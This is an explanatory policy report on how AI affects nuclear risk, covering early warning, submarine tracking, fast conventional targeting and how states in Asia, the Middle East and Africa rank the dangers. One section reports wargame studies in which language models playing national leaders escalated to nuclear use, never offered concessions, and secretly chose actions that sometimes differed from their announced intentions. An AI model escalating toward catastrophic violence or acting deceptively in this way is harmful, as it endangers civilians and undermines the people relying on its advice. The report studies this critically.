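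A rational government would probably not accept even a 4% chance of losing its cities. But the state that owns the submarines cannot be sure of this, and it does not know how good its rival's tracking is. It may therefore build more weapons, give local commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack. In a severe crisis, it might even strike first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Its rival could see these preparations and come to the same conclusion.

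Launching on warning would also make false alarms much more dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its submarines has to act on the alarm. If it were confident they would survive, it could wait to see whether missiles actually land.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon expose all of a state's nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to locate every weapon at the same time and track them all until its own missiles arrived. The other side can use decoys, move its forces more often and use AI to find out which of its habits reveal their location. There is no public evidence that any state can reliably locate and track all of a large arsenal. A small arsenal is more vulnerable because there are fewer weapons to find. But fear of exposure can lead states to take some of these dangerous precautions even if the technology falls short.

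### Conventional war at high speed

AI can also help turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. Nuclear-armed neighbours sometimes fight each other with conventional weapons, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025. The US forces' pace of about 340 targets a day in Iran gives some idea of how fast such a war could become. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes an attempt to speed up targeting further.

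One problem is that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. A radar may warn of both air raids and nuclear missiles, and a headquarters may command both kinds of force. An attacker that bombs the radar to clear the way for its aircraft may look as if it is blinding its enemy before a nuclear strike.

Striking targets faster makes such mistakes more frequent. Suppose one target in 1,000 also serves the enemy's nuclear forces and the attacker's planners fail to notice. An army that strikes 34 targets a day will hit one of these about once a month, while an army that strikes 340 will hit one about every three days, perhaps before diplomats have explained the previous strike. Rapid losses could also convince the weaker side that its nuclear weapons are all it has left. Garcia warns that leaders may feel they must authorise a response before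 they fully understand the situation.

A ban on AI in nuclear command could reduce false alarms and bad advice, but it would do little about surveillance of hidden forces, such as submarines, or fast conventional targeting, because neither depends on AI in nuclear command. Governments that say they are worried about "AI and nuclear weapons" may have any of these problems in mind. Backup sensors, for example, would reassure a government that fears false alarms, but not one that fears a rapid war on its border.

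### When language models played the leaders

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which models controlled invented countries during a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. The models, which developers have since replaced, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

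Newer models also escalated in a more elaborate experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

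| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but this figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level, which the game then raised at random to represent an accident. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

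Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be completely separated from that of the rest of the scenario. There were too few games to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

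*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

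The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this gap bias, because the countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the gap may be appropriate.

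GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so its very different results must come largely from the set-up. They differ partly because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a 28% chance over 16 turns, still well below 64%. The rest of the difference may come from opponents that also escalated, random accidents and rules that produced a winner every time. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, which could have encouraged the models to act in character.

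Neither experiment shows how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. No government is known to let a language model make this decision, and neither study gave the same task to human leaders or officers for comparison. The multiple-choice format also left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as calling an ally or asking for more information. The results are more relevant to the use of language models as advisers. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one time and restraint the next, given the same facts, is not a good adviser, and an officer who asks only once will not notice the inconsistency.

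Studying people and models together would be more useful. The hidden-error test for people who review AI-recommended targets would also work with officers in a simulated nuclear crisis, and researchers could vary the deadline. Jensen and colleagues also call for comparing models with people and studying how the two interact.

### The case for AI in nuclear command

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Agahi writes that it could improve warnings by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier missiles, combining the result with other data and detecting when a broken sensor is causing odd readings. A program that detected the bad chip would have helped in 1980.

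In the earlier calculation, a filter that cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%. More importantly, there would be a false alarm about every 27 years instead of every three. But officers who rarely see an alarm may assume it is real, although ten out of eleven would still be false. A stricter filter could also discard the warning of a real attack, and a government that feared this might not trust the filter.

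AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and it takes 20 minutes to detect them, assess the data and send out an order to fire. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide, or 15 if AI makes the assessment five minutes faster. The leader gains this time only if the armed forces don't use it to add new steps or demand an earlier answer. Hays recommends putting resilience ahead of speed for this reason. AI that kept communications working under attack could help even more, since a leader who can still order retaliation later has less reason to fire immediately.

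Governments could get much of this extra time without AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would reduce the pressure to act on a warning. But nuclear powers have kept such plans for decades, so it is reasonable to improve the warnings in the meantime.

Finally, AI could help verify arms control agreements. The image analysis that might find mobile missiles for a first strike could also count them for a treaty, or detect a new, undeclared base. There is less to verify now, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

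The case for AI is strongest for tasks where mistakes are easy to find and correct, such as maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says planning and the safety and security of the weapons could also benefit. The case is weakest for automatic retaliation, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls highly risky. Early warning is in between, because AI could remove many errors but the remaining ones could be catastrophic.

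### Why nobody knows how likely it is

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record puts only a loose limit on the annual risk. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n years, its yearly probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 81 years, the upper limit is about 3.7% a year, or roughly 31% over a decade. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero. Nearly all of those years came before modern AI, so they cannot show how much AI changes the risk.

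Engineers have a similar problem when they test a warning system. To be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without any. They can run simulations much faster, but a simulation contains only the confusing events that somebody thought of. Measuring the detection rate is even harder, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to detect. A program has to learn from missile tests, space launches and invented attacks, and a real attack might look different.

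Secrecy adds to these risks. Governments do not publish most of their false alarms, procedures or the accuracy of their systems, and they have some good reasons not to, since an enemy could use the details. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Outsiders could then at least learn which of the six functions involve AI, even without seeing the software.

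Knowing how well the software works isn't enough to estimate the risk of nuclear use, because the risk also depends on how people respond to the software. If AI halves the number of false alarms but doubles the chance that a leader acts on one, the risk from false alarms stays the same. Engineers can roughly estimate the change in the number of false alarms, but the chance that a leader acts on one is harder to estimate because it depends on a handful of people in a situation none of them has faced.

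## Why do states in Asia and the Middle East rank the risks so differently?

Asian states do not all rank the risks the same way. According to Afina, states at the 2024 consultation in Singapore disagreed about whether to put misuse by "malicious" actors, harm to civilians or strategic stability first. They did not necessarily see these priorities as mutually exclusive, and one danger can lead to another. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, and about two weeks later India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were attacking each other with missiles and drones. A government that wanted to prevent a repeat could reasonably focus first on armed groups, the protection of civilians or strategic stability.

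Afina does not name the states in each group, so matching priorities to subregions is partly guesswork, based on each state's rivals, armed forces and government publications. The letters to the Secretary-General help with only a few countries. According to the United Nations, the Asian states that replied in time were China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea. No Arab Gulf state did, nor did the Philippines or Viet Nam, which have two of the sharpest maritime disputes with China.

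### Disputed waters and imported systems

Maritime security was a central and contentious subject at the Singapore meeting. In the South China Sea, China's claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Viet Nam, Malaysia and Brunei. Governments in the region want AI to help them watch their sea borders. Afina writes that they are interested in autonomy partly because radio links are difficult and sometimes impossible to maintain on the high seas.

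An uncrewed patrol boat that can act without instructions can cause an incident that nobody ordered. For example, it might lose contact with its operators and meet a foreign fishing boat that refuses to move, whose crew may be ordinary fishermen or may be working for a foreign coast guard. If the patrol boat rams them, the fishing boat's government has to guess whether the collision was ordered, and the patrol boat's government may not know what happened until contact returns. People at the Singapore meeting also talked at length about "grey zone" operations, and a collision like this would be hard to classify.

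For a South East Asian government, such an incident is probably a more immediate worry than AI in nuclear command. No state in the subregion has nuclear weapons, and a treaty makes it a nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose members have agreed not to have or host them. Most of these governments also buy advanced equipment abroad, and software that recognises ships well in the North Sea may do badly among small wooden boats in a crowded strait. A state with these concerns might rank misuse or harm to civilians first, but it mainly wants to know whether the system will work in its own waters.

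Singapore's published principles fit this description. In 2021 its defence ministry said that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. All four principles concern how a system behaves and who answers for it, rather than a particular enemy.

In early 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on cooperation on AI in the defence sector. Several participants in that year's Asia-Pacific consultation mentioned it to Afina. The statement is good evidence that military AI is on the regional agenda, but weak evidence that ASEAN's members rank the risks the same way. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members include both states that dispute China's claims and close partners of China. They can agree to cooperate much more easily than they can agree that escalation at sea is the main danger, because naming that danger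 would raise the question of who might escalate.

### Four days in May

South Asia has the clearest reason to worry about nuclear escalation. India and Pakistan share a long border, each country's missiles could reach the other's cities within minutes, and government participants in 2025 spoke of a lack of mutual trust. The two countries have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but neither agreement covers drones or AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate.

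India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, and both used drones and loitering munitions against each other in large numbers for the first time. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops. These are wartime claims, and each government had reason to exaggerate the other's attacks and its own defences.

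Two nuclear powers fought with large numbers of drones and stopped after four days, but much less is known about AI's role. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that "autonomous munitions" had been used in the fighting, The Standard reported. That may be accurate even if the weapons used little AI. A Harop can circle over an area and dive at a radar by following its signal, which does not require machine learning. An operator can also steer it by camera. Experts at the 2025 round tables said that AI-driven capabilities had helped to accelerate the escalation, but the public record does not show how much AI shortened any decision or whether it chose any target.

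Officials from the Asia-Pacific met in Seoul for their consultation ten days after the ceasefire, and those from West Asia and the Middle East met in Islamabad about four weeks later. The fighting gave Pakistan a vivid example of a danger it had been describing for at least two years, but it does not seem to have pushed nuclear risk up Pakistan's list. Pakistan had already put nuclear weapons first in its letter to the Secretary-General, which arrived before the UN's deadline of 11 April. In 2023 it had proposed that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, add military AI to its agenda. Its ambassador also told the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2025 that military AI could set off arms races and destabilise regions, according to APP, Pakistan's state news agency.

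### What India and Pakistan wrote

The two neighbours describe military AI so differently that a reader might not guess they face each other.

| Subject | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First danger listed, with four paragraphs | Not mentioned |
| Armed groups | One sentence at the end of the list of dangers | Not mentioned |
| Humanitarian law | AI will struggle to replicate the human judgement the law requires | AI could improve compliance |
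| What to restrict | Autonomous weapons without human control; AI that could enable pre-emptive strikes | Uses of AI, not the technology or its components |
| Where to negotiate | UN bodies, with the Conference on Disarmament dealing with nuclear risks | No forum named |

In its four paragraphs, Pakistan expresses fears about machines in nuclear command, decision-support software and autonomous weapons in a conventional war, and surveillance that gives a state "a false sense of confidence" that it could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. These fears make sense for Pakistan because India has larger conventional forces. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has not, because it relies on its nuclear weapons to deter an Indian invasion. If AI helped India win a conventional war faster or find Pakistan's missiles, Pakistan would have less time and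 fewer weapons with which to deter it.

Pakistan's proposed measures would address this problem. It wants nuclear-armed states to keep human judgement in decisions about nuclear use, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear command systems or manipulate their data, and to restrain AI capabilities that could lead to pre-emptive strikes. The last measure would probably constrain India more than Pakistan, so the order of dangers in Pakistan's letter is partly a negotiating position, even if its fear is sincere.

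Pakistan's short treatment of armed groups is more surprising, because militants kill many people there every year. A ranking by likelihood would put armed groups near the top, but Pakistan seems to give most weight to impact, and to the one opponent that could destroy it as a state.

India's silence is harder to interpret. India's *UNSG Submission*, the updated version of its letter, accepts that military AI poses ethical, legal and security challenges but ranks none of them. The government wants human judgement and oversight, opposes "stigmatization of technology" and asks that nobody restrict access to AI for development. It is also writing a framework to evaluate AI in its defence sector by five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

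India regularly accuses Pakistan of supporting terrorism across the border, yet its letter does not mention armed groups either, so its omissions do not show a lack of concern. A better explanation is that India avoids presenting its security as a regional problem. *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 180 to 2 for a resolution on regional control of conventional arms put forward by Pakistan and Belarus, with India and Israel voting against. India has long held that arms control is a global issue, according to Mishra's *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (2026). The resolution was not about AI, but the same reasoning would discourage India from describing a special nuclear danger in South Asia.

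*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, notes that India faces a nuclear-armed China as well as Pakistan, and that it fought a border clash with China in 2020. A deal with Pakistan alone would restrict India's forces but not China's. The paper finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because politicians keep tight control of the weapons and India's military AI industry is still young. India restated its five principles in October 2025, so the fighting in May seems to have changed its public position as little as it changed Pakistan's.

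The two governments may also have drawn opposite lessons from the fighting. Pakistan can cite four days of drone and missile attacks between nuclear powers as proof of the danger, while an Indian planner can note that the fighting stopped well short of nuclear use. The outcome of one crisis cannot settle which of them is right, because a crisis with a one in 20 chance of nuclear war would end without one 19 times out of 20.

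### Neighbours of North Korea and China

Japan and South Korea also have nuclear-armed rivals nearby, but no nuclear weapons of their own. They rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. North Korea's missiles can reach both countries. China has agreed with the United States that humans should control nuclear decisions, but it is quickly building up its forces nearby.

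AI could both strengthen South Korea's defence and increase the danger from North Korea. South Korea's plans include striking North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent, and AI could help it find the launchers in time. But a 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers North Korea's command system. The better South Korea and the United States become at finding launchers and leaders, the more reason North Korea has to prepare for such a strike. A South Korean official could therefore rank the threat to strategic stability first and still want more AI for the army.

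Reliance on an ally also complicates how a state ranks the risks. Japan and South Korea could suffer if an American warning system, which neither government controls, made a mistake in a crisis over Korea or Taiwan. They could also suffer if North Korea or China came to believe that the United States would respond too slowly or not at all. AI in American nuclear command could increase the risk of a warning error but reduce doubts about the American response, so allied governments may have mixed feelings about limiting it.

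Both countries also have very low birth rates, and their armed forces struggle to find recruits. In 2025, participants told Afina that AI could help ageing societies make up for a shortage of military personnel. A government that expects to have too few soldiers has a strong reason to avoid rules that would stop it from using machines, whichever risk it ranks highest.

South Korea has done more than most states to get military AI discussed. It co-organised the consultations and hosted the 2024 summit, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Security Council debate at which Asif spoke. Several Latin American states objected to the 2024 summit document's reference to nuclear weapons. The reference suggests that South Korea wanted the subject included, or at least did not mind it, but a host has to accommodate many governments, so the document is not a reliable guide to South Korea's own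 ranking.

### The Pacific islands

The Pacific island states hardly appear in this evidence, and none replied to the Secretary-General in time. In 2025, participants from the wider region said that money was short and that people did not always see the issue as urgent, partly because few had heard of it.

Among Pacific island states, only Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga have regular armed forces, so most governments there would encounter military AI through other countries' use of it around them. Some might be most interested in tools that forecast storms or detect illegal fishing. Others might put nuclear risk first, because the United States, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific. The consultations don't show how Pacific governments rank these concerns, and summaries of "Asia-Pacific" priorities in practice describe Asian ones.

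### Islamabad, June 2025

The officials who met in Islamabad on 17 and 18 June 2025 to discuss the risks of military AI were concerned with more than South Asia. Israel had begun bombing Iran, including its nuclear facilities, on 13 June, and the war lasted until 24 June. Some of the states at the meeting were Iran's neighbours.

The "deep concern" about AI and nuclear weapons that Afina recorded is hard to trace to one cause. A nuclear-armed state co-hosted the meeting, two nuclear powers had fought the month before, and an undeclared nuclear power was at war that week. Any of these could have drawn delegates' attention to nuclear weapons. We would need to know which states spoke, and whether they had said the same before May, to tell which mattered.

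Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it. Its neighbours have also worried for decades about both its arsenal and Iran's nuclear programme. Government participants in 2025 said that AI in conflicts involving nuclear-armed states could affect neighbouring states. A country such as Jordan would suffer from a nuclear exchange in the region, but it has no part in any state's nuclear command and can do little except press the nuclear powers to be careful.

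The human-centric approach that most governments at the meeting supported may reflect this, since human control is one of the few things a bystander can demand without knowing how another state's systems work. States can also accept that demand without conceding much. Participants across the 2025 consultations disagreed about what the human element is, and some asked whether pressing a button counts. Some, particularly from West Asia and the Middle East, also saw a tension between national security and calls for transparency. If a state promises human control but keeps its procedures secret, its neighbours have to trust that it will keep the promise, and participants said there was little trust between states in the region.

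A year earlier in Istanbul, states had voiced a concern about armed groups that did not depend on nuclear weapons. According to Afina, many of those governments were fighting such groups in cluttered terrain that soldiers find hard to reach, where drones are especially useful. The groups can also get drones from foreign states. The Houthi movement in Yemen, for example, has attacked ships and Israel with Iranian-designed drones.

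When a state supplies an armed group's drones, the group's attacks can also lead to war between states. Suppose a group damages an oil terminal with drones from a foreign government. The government that owns the terminal may retaliate against the supplier as well as the group, and if either government has a nuclear-armed ally, the crisis can escalate quickly. The priorities from Istanbul and Islamabad may therefore concern different parts of the same problem. A rule that stopped states from giving AI-guided drones to armed groups would address the first part, and human control over nuclear weapons would address the second.

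Governments in the region also want the technology. By 2024 the Gulf states had a joint programme to invest in AI, including for military use. They may support human control partly because it would let them keep buying AI as long as a person remains in charge.

### Has the war on Iran changed priorities?

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, after all ten consultations and the A Coruña summit. What governments said at those meetings cannot reflect the war, so evidence of a change has to come from later statements.

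Pakistan's statements suggest that the Iran war gave it new evidence for its ranking of the risks without changing the order. In November 2026 its envoy told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must remain strictly under human control and that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The first statement repeats the main point of Pakistan's 2025 letter. The second has more weight after the rapid, AI-supported US strikes on Iran, but Pakistan had already warned in 2025 about AI in conventional war and the "machine speed" of combat. In September 2025 Asif had also asked for a ban on applications without meaningful human control, as APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence* reports.

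The two Indian analysts at ORF drew a different lesson. In April 2026 they argued that the rapid adoption of AI in the wars in Ukraine and West Asia meant India had to avoid "doctrinal rigidity". They want India to modernise its nuclear command so that it can still retaliate after an attack. They do not speak for the government, but their argument shows how a war can increase a country's demand for AI as well as its fear of it. A state that watches an opponent's air defences collapse may conclude that lacking the technology is the greatest risk.

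The states closest to the war matter more here than India or Pakistan. Iran has been the target of an AI-supported campaign, and the strike on the school in Minab gave it a strong reason to stress harm to civilians. Its Arab neighbours might worry more about drones and missiles, or about how little time they would have to stay out of the next war. But the Arab Gulf states have no letters from 2025 to compare with their later statements, and Afina did not name them in the consultations. Even if one of them now put AI targeting first, it would be hard to show that it had ranked the danger lower before.

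### Does a nuclear neighbour predict a nuclear ranking?

States near a nuclear rival seem likely to worry most about AI and nuclear weapons, since they have the most to lose. Resolution 80/23 calls for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, and ORF's analysts think the voting pattern shows how states without nuclear weapons, particularly those close to nuclear-armed ones, perceive the danger.

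The vote alone cannot support that conclusion. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. About 40 states without nuclear weapons share a land border with a nuclear-armed one. Even if all of them voted in favour, roughly two thirds of the 118 votes came from states without such a border. Land borders are a crude measure, since they leave out Japan and include Ireland, but even under a better measure, most states would not be neighbours of a nuclear rival. A proper test would compare support among states near a nuclear-armed one with the average for all participating states without nuclear weapons, which was 73% (118 of 162).

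Pakistan put nuclear risk first in its letter but abstained on the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Pakistan thought the text left out nuclear dangers of AI beyond command systems, and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose. A state can therefore decline to support a resolution on nuclear risk because it thinks the resolution covers too little of that risk.

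What governments said about their priorities is better evidence than the vote, and it gives the idea only limited support.

| State or group | Nuclear-armed rival nearby | What it said about nuclear risk | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | India | First in its letter | Yes |
| India | China and Pakistan | Nothing in its letter | No |
| Several states in West Asia and the Middle East | Israel, for some | Deep concern in 2025 | Partly |
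| Some African states | None | A priority in 2024 | No |
| Other African states | None | Less relevant to their region in 2024 | Yes |

India is the most important exception, because it has two nuclear rivals next door and still left the subject out. Having them so close probably affects how much Indian officials worry in private, but what a government says in public also depends on whether it would gain from the restraints that might follow. Pakistan would gain if both countries limited AI that helps find nuclear weapons, while India might lose an advantage over Pakistan and fall behind China.

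If that explanation is right, other nuclear powers with weak conventional forces should also want such limits. North Korea is the obvious case because its much stronger opponents are trying to find its missiles, but it voted against the resolution. It may have objected to any outside say over its weapons, or it may have thought, like Pakistan, that the resolution left out the AI it fears most. The explanation could still be right, but Pakistan is the only clear case that supports it.

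## Does AI in nuclear command matter to regions without nuclear weapons?

African states disagreed about how much AI in nuclear command matters to their region at the 2024 consultation in Nairobi. According to Afina, some wanted to prioritize its possibly existential risks, while others thought these risks were less relevant to the region and that other dangers mattered more. Afina does not explain either group's reasoning, but African treaties, votes and UN speeches suggest possible reasons. The dispute did not necessarily weaken the general wish for a united African position on military AI.

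### Why it might be a low priority

No African state has nuclear weapons. South Africa, the only one that ever built any, dismantled its six around 1990. The Treaty of Pelindaba, signed in 1996 and in force since 2009, makes the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone, like South East Asia. Africa therefore has no nuclear command system to add AI to, and African officials have no direct say over the systems elsewhere.

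Africa is also an unlikely target. Under a protocol to the treaty, nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against its members or threaten to do so. Britain, China, France and Russia have ratified the protocol, while the United States has only signed it. India, which the protocol does not cover, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it would respect the African zone (transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

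Officials' time is also scarce, since few armed forces have staff who work only on AI. Nuclear command is an especially demanding subject because so much about it is secret, and working on it leaves less time for insurgents' drones. Fighting in the Sahel kills thousands of people each year, so a defence ministry there can set its priorities without studying nuclear escalation.

At the UN in October 2025, Cameroon asked what message governments send to people "lacking food, medicine, and schools" when they invest more in weapons (Acheson, 2025, *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*). The question was about military spending in general. A government that shares this concern could focus on needs at home, but it could also press the nuclear powers to disarm.

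### Why distance may not protect Africa

A nuclear-weapon-free zone cannot protect a region from the effects of a nuclear war elsewhere. African countries have already been exposed to fallout from a foreign power's weapons. France exploded 17 nuclear devices in the Algerian Sahara between 1960 and 1966, and fallout from the first spread across much of West Africa. Ghana froze French assets in protest. In 1964 African leaders called for a continent free of nuclear weapons, which eventually led to the Treaty of Pelindaba.

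Fallout is radioactive dust, and the heaviest of it usually lands within a few hundred kilometres of the explosion. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would therefore probably send little fallout to most of Africa. But Egypt borders Israel, so a nuclear war in the Middle East could contaminate North Africa directly.

Egypt told the First Committee that the risks of bringing AI into any stage of a nuclear weapon's life were real and not just possible, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It wanted an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence. Zimbabwe also called the risks real and said that AI should never be able to make launch decisions. Having a nuclear-armed neighbour may help explain Egypt's concern, but Zimbabwe is thousands of kilometres from any nuclear-armed state.

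For most of Africa, the greatest danger from a distant nuclear war is probably hunger. The heat from burning cities could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, and it could block sunlight for years. Colder weather would shorten the growing season in North America, Europe and China, and grain exporters might keep their grain for their own people. African countries that import much of their wheat would then have to find other suppliers or pay far more, even if their own fields were barely affected.

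### How many people could starve?

*A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) examines a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan that puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It uses six crop models to estimate harvests, then traces the losses through the food trade network. The world cools by about 1.8°C. Over five years, production falls by an average of 13% for maize and 11% for wheat, with the worst losses in the north. Reserves and trade make up for most of the shortage in the first year, but by the fifth year, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people have lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat supply, and the shortages spread to food-insecure countries far from the war.

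Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated deaths in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They assumed that international food trade stops and that countries share out their remaining food so as to keep as many people as possible alive. These are four of their six scenarios:

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by the end of year two (millions) |
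|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest war scenario, hunger threatens more than nine times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those who go hungry could live outside India and Pakistan. The 500-weapon scenario is less useful as a forecast because the two countries together have only about 350 warheads.

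The biggest dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, simulated a similar 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect. Robock, Toon and Bardeen (2019) replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the amount of fuel strongly affects how high the soot rises. The 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide little evidence, because only Hiroshima burned in a firestorm and nobody measured the soot from either city.

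The estimates also depend on assumptions about food. Xia and colleagues did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops, and some trade would probably continue. But panic buying and export bans could cause hunger even if harvests fell less than the models predict. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, chaired by a physicist from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is due to report in 2027 and may narrow the range of estimates.

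These estimates could change a distant state's ranking. The state in the earlier invented example expected 800 deaths from armed groups and 200 from nuclear use, based on a 0.001 probability of a nuclear war that would kill 200,000 of its people. The 255 million deaths in the smallest scenario are about 3% of humanity. If the state has 30 million people and loses the same share, the war would kill 900,000 of them. At the same probability, nuclear use would account for 900 expected deaths and rank first. Expected nuclear deaths could be far below 200 if Reisner and colleagues are right about the soot, and would also be much lower if the most likely form of nuclear use is one or two weapons rather than 100.

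### What the two sides really dispute

Both African groups can agree that armed groups are killing people now and that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They may disagree about how likely AI is to cause such a war and how soon. Even if they agree on that, the word "relevant" suggests they may disagree about whether people outside the region count or whether African governments can do anything about the danger.

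Suppose the distant state can assign one small team of officials to either problem. If the team worked on armed groups, it would cut the danger from them by 10% and save an expected 80 lives. The smallest war in the table would kill about 282 million people, including deaths from famine. At a probability of 0.001, that is 282,000 expected deaths worldwide. The table shows what the team would achieve by working on nuclear command instead.

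| Reduction in the nuclear danger | Expected lives saved at home | Expected lives saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 282 |

A government that counts only its own citizens should assign the team to armed groups in both cases, even though nuclear use causes more expected deaths at home (900, against 800 from armed groups). Nuclear command would be the better choice at the larger reduction only if the war were about 90 times more likely. A government that counts everyone equally should choose armed groups if the team's influence is small and nuclear command if it is large.

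There is little evidence about how much states without nuclear weapons influence the nuclear powers. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued in December 2026 that a conference of such states had affected the nuclear powers. As Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, she pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that expanded compensation for test victims. Even if the conference contributed to these decisions, paying compensation is much easier for a nuclear power than letting outsiders influence how it commands its weapons.

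A government can exert influence by voting for a UN resolution, which takes almost no staff time. It can therefore support limits on AI in nuclear command and still assign all its experts to the risk from armed groups. Drafting a resolution and winning support for it takes much more work, and the states that took this on were mostly Latin American.

### Latin America's long campaign

Latin America and the Caribbean became the first populated region to ban nuclear weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war over weapons in the region, Mexico led negotiations on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which governments signed in 1967. All 33 states in the region have since joined. The treaty bars them from testing, making, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons, and an agency in Mexico City monitors compliance.

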